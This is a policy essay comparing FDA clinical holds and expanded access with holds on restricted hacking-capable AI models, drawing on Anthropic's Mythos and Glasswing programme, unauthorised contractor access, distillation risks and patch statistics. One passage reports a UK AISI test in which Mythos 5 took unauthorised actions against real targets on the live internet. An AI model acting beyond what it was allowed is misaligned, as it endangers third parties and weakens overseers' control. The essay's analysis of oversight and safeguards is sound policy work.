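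Austin criticises both executives and officials because a handful of them make these decisions privately, without political accountability. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Voters can't judge whether a classifier works, but they have as much right as Altman to an opinion on how many "bad things" to accept. This is a good reason for Congress to set the level of risk and for specialists to judge whether a model meets it.

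### How US drug regulators end a hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from testing an experimental drug on people by imposing a clinical hold (21 CFR 312.42). A hold can delay a planned trial or suspend a running one. The FDA can impose one if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the investigators aren't qualified, or the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the danger. It can stop one trial and let the company's others continue.

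The procedure has five main steps:

- The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
- If that fails, it orders the hold, by telephone if necessary, and briefly explains why.
- It gives the company a written explanation as soon as possible, within 30 days at most.
- The company corrects the deficiencies, submits a complete response to the issues in the order and asks in writing for the hold to end.
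- The FDA has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and must give its reasons in writing.

If the FDA misses its deadline, the company still has to wait for permission to restart the trial, but it can ask the agency to reconsider the hold. If all the trials of a drug under one application stay on hold for a year or more, the FDA may make the application inactive.

| | FDA clinical hold | Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
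|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written explanation within 30 days | A letter that, according to Anthropic, contained no specific details of the concern |
| How to end it | Correct the listed deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the FDA | No published condition |
| Deadline for a decision | 30 days after a complete response | None |
| Who usually decides | The director of the responsible review division | The Commerce Secretary |

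The drug procedure wouldn't necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The model was offline for about 18 days, while the FDA may take 30 days to explain a hold in writing and another 30 to consider the response. But under the drug procedure, a company knows what it must fix and when it will get an answer. If the government put Heron on hold under similar rules because its classifiers missed attacks written in foreign languages, the developer could retrain them, submit the new test results and demand a written decision. Officials couldn't then extend the hold over an unrelated complaint, such as the chief executive's attitude.

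The rules also treat silence from the FDA differently before and after someone has found a problem. Under section 312.40, a company can normally start its first trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. Once the FDA has imposed a hold, however, the hold stays in place if the agency doesn't respond. The same combination would suit a dangerous AI model. A government that found nothing wrong in its review period couldn't delay the release by failing to answer, and a developer whose model had a known serious fault couldn't release it by waiting.

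### Access to an unapproved drug

Some patients can't wait for a drug's trials to finish. Under section 312.305, the FDA can allow them to receive the drug outside a trial, an arrangement called expanded access, if it finds that three conditions hold. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition with no comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment. The possible benefit must justify the risk. Giving the patient the drug must not interfere with starting, running or completing the trials that could support its approval for that use.

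The last condition protects future patients. If anyone could get a promising drug from a doctor, fewer people would join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and the company might never learn whether the drug works. The rules get stricter as the number of patients grows. For widespread use, the company must be actively pursuing approval, and the drug must normally be in a controlled trial or have completed its trials. Under Section 312.8, the company needs permission to charge patients and can charge only enough to cover certain costs, so that it can't sell an unapproved drug like an ordinary product. The regulations don't require a company to supply the drug.

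Under these rules, the hospital engineer could use Heron only if she needed it and couldn't find the same flaws with a model already on sale. The developer would also have to show that her access wouldn't delay the classifiers or the red-teaming needed for general release. Anthropic chose Glasswing members partly by how much harm an attack on them could do, which resembles the test of serious need. But no AI law discussed here requires a developer to show that early access won't interfere with the work needed for general release.

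### Where drugs and AI models differ

Most of the risk of an unapproved drug falls on the patient who agrees to take it. But if an engineer has access to a restricted AI model and an extortionist steals her account, he could use it to harm people who never agreed to the risk. So while a doctor can weigh the benefits and risks for each patient, an AI regulator also has to consider everyone the model could be used against.

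Unlike a clinical hold, which keeps patients safe by stopping a trial, an AI hold has to specify which tests may continue and how securely the developer must run them. Developers often need to keep running a model to repair its safeguards, and stopping all use of Heron would prevent red-teamers from gathering the evidence needed to end the hold. But a rule that allowed all testing would have permitted the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

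Drug regulators also have long experience of judging trials against agreed outcomes, such as whether patients live longer, and the drug stays the same after approval. But a new jailbreak can defeat Heron's safeguards the day after an authority approves them, and a new classifier can restore them by the following week. Approval would have to cover how the developer finds and fixes faults as well as the version on sale. If every classifier update needed a new permit, the rule would slow the repairs it was supposed to encourage.

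The biggest difference is that models without safeguards can catch up during a hold. A clinical hold applies to drug trials, so the closest equivalent to a model's general release is approval to sell a drug. The FDA usually aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review. In 2026, open-weight models took about five months to match leading closed models at hacking. A ten-month review of Heron would therefore last about twice as long as Heron's lead, and extortionists could spend the second half of the review using an equivalent model with no safeguards.

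An AI authority should have to give written reasons for a hold and meet deadlines, as in drug law, but the deadlines should be shorter. For a model held over its hacking ability, the authority might have three days to explain the hold and ten to answer the developer's response, with an extension only if a judge agrees. It could allow itself longer for biology, where a mistake could kill far more people and a software update can't repair the damage.

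## Does interim access defeat the purpose of holding a model back?

Interim access can defeat the purpose of a hold, but there is little public evidence that it did so in 2026. Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission from its launch day in April, reportedly for harmless work. They got in through a contractor that would probably have had access even under a full hold. The benefits of interim access were smaller than they first appeared, because defenders found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them.

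A hold can fail in five ways once some outsiders have the model. Approved users may misuse it, or other people may gain access through them. A rival may train a copy on the model's answers. Published fixes may show attackers where the flaws were. And a developer that earns money from vetted users may lose interest in finishing the safeguards.

### Misuse by approved users

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hostile cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

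This is the best evidence available, but it covers only what Anthropic noticed. The company credits its safeguards, which is a good explanation for Fable but a poor one for Mythos, because Glasswing partners used Mythos with no cyber blocks. A more likely reason is that Anthropic gave Mythos to only a few carefully chosen users. The period also ended before October, when individuals could first apply for Mythos, so the finding is weak evidence about the larger group that has access now.

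Approved use can also cause unintended harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test by Britain's AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off for the test. According to rud.is, AISI ran one challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July, and a model acted against real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI said in October that no harm had resulted.

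No identity check would have prevented this, since AISI is about as trustworthy as a user can be. A full hold wouldn't have prevented it either, because testers keep their access. But every additional partner that runs the model without safeguards is another place where the same thing could happen.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from its first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

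The source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, reportedly so that it wouldn't be detected. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group gave the model simple tasks such as creating websites. The group described its motive as curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

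At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August describes what seems to be the same incident, though The Next Web's account of the report doesn't connect the two. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic also reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

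There is no known harm, but the evidence for this is the group's own account and logs that only Anthropic has examined. It is also worrying that Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, because Glasswing depended on Anthropic noticing misuse quickly, and it seems to have noticed nothing for two weeks. If the group was building websites, though, monitors designed to detect hacking may have had nothing to flag.

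In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that each new partner made a leak more likely. He also thought China must already have the model if a random forum did, but offered no evidence.

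Lindner's general point is right, but this leak is a poor example of it. SiliconANGLE reports that the vendor evaluated Anthropic's models, so its role was to help build and test them. None of the accounts attributes the leak to a Glasswing partner. Even a developer that admits only testers has to control every contractor who can reach the model, because limiting which customers get access does little to prevent leaks through contractors.

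Criminals can also steal an approved customer's account. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. The report that rud.is discusses does not say that any of these accounts had access to Mythos. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about customers Anthropic has exempted from its data retention.

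### Copies trained on the model's answers

Distillation, or training another model on a model's answers, can pass on the dangerous abilities without the refusals. This was the possible use of April's unauthorised access that most worried thezvi.

Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that uses about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Collecting that many in two weeks means about 714 a day, which a program could do easily but a few curious people creating websites would not do by accident. Nobody has publicly reported that the group attempted distillation, or that any rival has trained a model on answers obtained through a Glasswing partner.

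The absence of a report is weak reassurance, because a rival that trained a copy this way would have good reason to hide it. Anthropic's defences were also incomplete. One has a smaller model paraphrase the notes Claude writes between actions, so that a copy learns less from them. Models that Anthropic trained on transcripts protected by its defences gained less on coding and hacking tests, though the results for biology were mixed. In mid-July, only Fable 5 had this protection, and Anthropic called its defences "not yet highly robust". Vetted users of Mythos therefore received answers more useful for training a copy than the public did.

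### Published fixes

Attackers have become quicker to exploit flaws once they are public, including flaws that a published fix reveals. The US government keeps a list of flaws known to be under attack. FOSSA, a software security company, cites a finding by another firm, Rapid7, that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in one year.

Defenders are much slower. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October item in *Infosecurity Magazine* listed alongside Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. If both figures hold for the same flaw, attackers have more than 80 days to use it.

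Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws Anthropic found. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck tracks published flaws that Anthropic's work brought to light. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 by November and found that attackers had used two. Nobody has shown that they learned of those two from the published repairs. The count will probably rise, since most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are not yet public.

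The flaws would still be dangerous if they were kept secret, because the next strong model may find them without help. Publishing a repair makes sense if users install it soon, but it does the most harm where old equipment never gets updated.

### Revenue and the will to finish the safeguards

No public evidence shows that income from vetted users has slowed any developer's work on safeguards. Anthropic's known actions suggest the opposite. It doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before it launched Fable 5, when Glasswing partners already had the model they wanted. In November it delayed a newer model because the classifiers weren't good enough, although it was selling Mythos to vetted customers.

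Customer demand could also lead a developer to end the hold too early. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 only 18 days later. The classifiers did well in tests, so Anthropic may simply have worked fast, but outsiders can't tell how much the waiting customers influenced the release date.

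Interim access can also erode a hold more slowly, in a way that is easier to see. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in June, August and October, and its starting prices for Mythos 5.2 are about a third of what Glasswing's partners were to pay for Mythos Preview. Each step was reasonable by itself, but together they turned an emergency programme into an ordinary product line, and Anthropic never announced a decision to end the hold on the unrestricted model.

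### How many flaws did defenders fix?

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

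Anthropic has not published how many flaws its partners have fixed. The main known figure is for Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. A single Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, which suggests that other partners also fixed many flaws.

The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's first totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures in the table come from Garrity's counts of Anthropic's public ledger, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

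| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | About 5,100 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that repairs amounted to less than 1% of the findings. By November he thought the result looked like "a staggering failure". Comparing repairs with all findings is too harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to Anthropic's (2026) notes on the dashboard, the findings include every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Maintainers had patched about 6% of reported flaws in May and 4% in November. That is still very low, and they patched only 15 more flaws in the eight weeks to 2 November.

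This is partly because many of the reports were new. The ledger also misses some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. Garrity's own count of published flaws is more than twice the number the ledger lists as fixed.

Garrity also noticed that more than 1,600 entries had become duplicates since September, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase isn't evidence of that. The duplicates do mean the earlier totals were too high, and Anthropic lowered three of them in November.

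The main obstacle was the time people needed to check, report and patch flaws. Of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical by May, human experts had checked 1,752. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

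In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, received 45 reports. Poireault reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by 6 November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic advertises 94% accuracy, but that figure covers only findings that an outside firm has already reviewed, and it counts duplicates as correct.

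Companies that own their code can patch it much faster because they don't depend on volunteers. According to Anthropic, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but this doesn't explain why it hasn't published a count of its partners' repairs. That count would be the best number for judging whether Glasswing worked.

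### How much of the benefit needed Mythos?

If older models could have found the same flaws, Anthropic could have given defenders most of the benefit without letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

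The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, published high and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic and OpenAI were subsidising this work, so defenders were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

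Epoch concluded that the advantage for defenders was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. This is important because checking reports was the bottleneck. A model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real before a human spends time on it.

This also makes the trade less favourable than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The new model improved most at the ability attackers want, while much of the defenders' gain came from money and attention. During a hold, a developer should therefore first pay for large searches with models that are already public, and use the new model only on code where those searches have stopped finding anything.

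### Were 63 days enough?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. For most open-source flaws, that was too little time for the repairs to reach users.

Anthropic's disclosure policy follows the industry's usual 90-day limit, so a flaw the company reported on 7 April could stay secret and unpatched until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, so the average presumably leaves out flaws that are slow to patch.

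Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in hospital software on the first day and takes three weeks to confirm and report it. The maintainer takes two weeks to write the fix, and the hospital takes three months to install it. The hospital is protected from the flaw after about 125 days, roughly twice as long as the gap between the two models. Firefox users got their fixes much sooner because their browser can update itself.

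Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks, so the public didn't get everything Mythos could do. That makes the 63 days less important, since the repairs didn't all have to be in place by June. The more important deadline was the arrival of a similar model without effective safeguards. GLM-5.3, which came close to that description, launched in mid-August. The hospital in the example would have finished a few days before that launch. The ledger still showed only 202 repairs in September, so most open-source projects on Anthropic's list missed the deadline.

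### A worked comparison

Suppose releasing Heron, the imaginary hacking model, without finished safeguards would cause harm *h* and bring benefit *b* each week, measured in the same units. The safeguards will take *T* weeks, and a rival will release an equally dangerous model after *R* weeks. A hold prevents harm only until one of these happens, so it prevents harm for min(*T*, *R*) weeks. It delays the benefit for all *T* weeks. Compared with open release, a full hold is worth:

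*h* · min(*T*, *R*) − *b* · *T*

Vetted access keeps a share *β* of the benefit but also lets through a share *λ* of the harm. It is worth:

(1 − *λ*) · *h* · min(*T*, *R*) − (1 − *β*) · *b* · *T*

Let *h* be 10, *b* 4, *T* 12 and *β* 0.5. If the rival needs 26 weeks, a full hold is worth 120 − 48 = 72. Vetted access is worth 120(1 − *λ*) − 24, or 96 − 120*λ*. This is more than the full hold only if *λ* is below 0.2, meaning less than a fifth of the harm gets through.

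If the rival needs only 4 weeks, a full hold is worth 40 − 48 = −8, so even open release would be better. Vetted access is worth 16 − 40*λ*, which beats a full hold when *λ* is below 0.6 but beats open release only when *λ* is below 0.4.

| | Rival after 26 weeks | Rival after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full hold | 72 | −8 |
| Vetted access, *λ* = 0.05 | 90 | 14 |
| Vetted access, *λ* = 0.2 | 72 | 8 |
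| Vetted access, *λ* = 0.5 | 36 | −4 |
| Open release | 0 | 0 |

When the rival is slower than the safeguards, the limit on *λ* is *βb*/*h*. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, *h* might be 100 and *b* might be 1. With the same *β*, vetted access would have to keep *λ* below 0.005. This is why a developer can reasonably give hundreds of organisations access to a hacking model but only a handful of laboratories access to a biological one.

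The model leaves out several things, and some of them can reverse its result:

- Defenders can use the rival's model too. If the hold stops costing them anything once the rival arrives, a full hold with a 4-week rival is worth 40 − 16 = 24 instead of −8, and vetted access again has to keep *λ* below 0.2.
- Repairs last. A flaw that a vetted user fixes in the third week stays fixed after the hold ends, which makes vetted access more valuable than the formula suggests. But the benefit arrives only when users install the repair, so *β* may be close to zero in the first weeks.
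- Access can change *T*. Measured against a release with finished safeguards, a full hold loses 4 units a week, and vetted access with *λ* at 0.1 loses 3. If having paying users delays the safeguards from 12 weeks to 16, vetted access loses 48 units, exactly as much as the 12-week full hold.
- Harm doesn't arrive evenly. If a vetted user's answers let a rival train a copy, *λ* can jump from almost nothing to almost one, and stay there after the developer has closed the account.
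- The people who benefit and the people who are harmed may be different. A hospital outside the programme bears some of the risk and gets none of the help.

Nobody can measure *λ* yet. A low value is plausible, because there are no known cases of misuse by approved users of Mythos and the known unauthorised use did no reported harm. But Anthropic failed to notice one unauthorised group for two weeks. It also discovered that biological classifiers were missing on its contractors' platforms, and said this made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

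### When access supports a hold and when it replaces one

Interim access supports a hold when approved users do something that makes general release safer, as the Glasswing partners who repaired their own products did. Giving access to an organisation that uses Heron only to get ahead of its competitors doesn't support the hold, even if the developer has carefully checked the organisation's identity. The developer should be able to say what work each new group will do, and should admit the next group only when someone is available to deal with what it finds. By May, having another hundred organisations search open-source code would mostly have lengthened the queue of bugs waiting to be fixed. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October experts still considered repair the real bottleneck.

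The access also has to be narrow enough for the developer to see and stop misuse. The developer needs records of every user's activity, including contractors', and a way to cut off one user without shutting down the programme. Where defenders need only a list of flaws, the developer can give them the model's outputs without direct access, which also makes distillation much harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) described this arrangement in August.

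Finally, work on the safeguards has to continue on a schedule that doesn't depend on how the vetted users are doing. It helps to publish the condition for ending the interim period and to set a date when interim access expires unless the developer renews it and explains why. Otherwise the developer faces little pressure to finish the safeguards, because the most influential customers already have the model and the people still waiting have little power to hurry the developer.

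Once the developer stops working towards general release, interim access becomes a permanent licensing system. This has largely happened with Mythos. The public got Fable, and by December Anthropic was selling the unrestricted version through its verification programmes and had announced no date for general release. That may well be the right arrangement for a model that writes exploits, since no classifier can reliably tell a penetration tester from an extortionist. But a licence that lasts for years needs safeguards that a two-month emergency programme can do without, such as published grounds for refusal and an appeal to somebody other than the seller.
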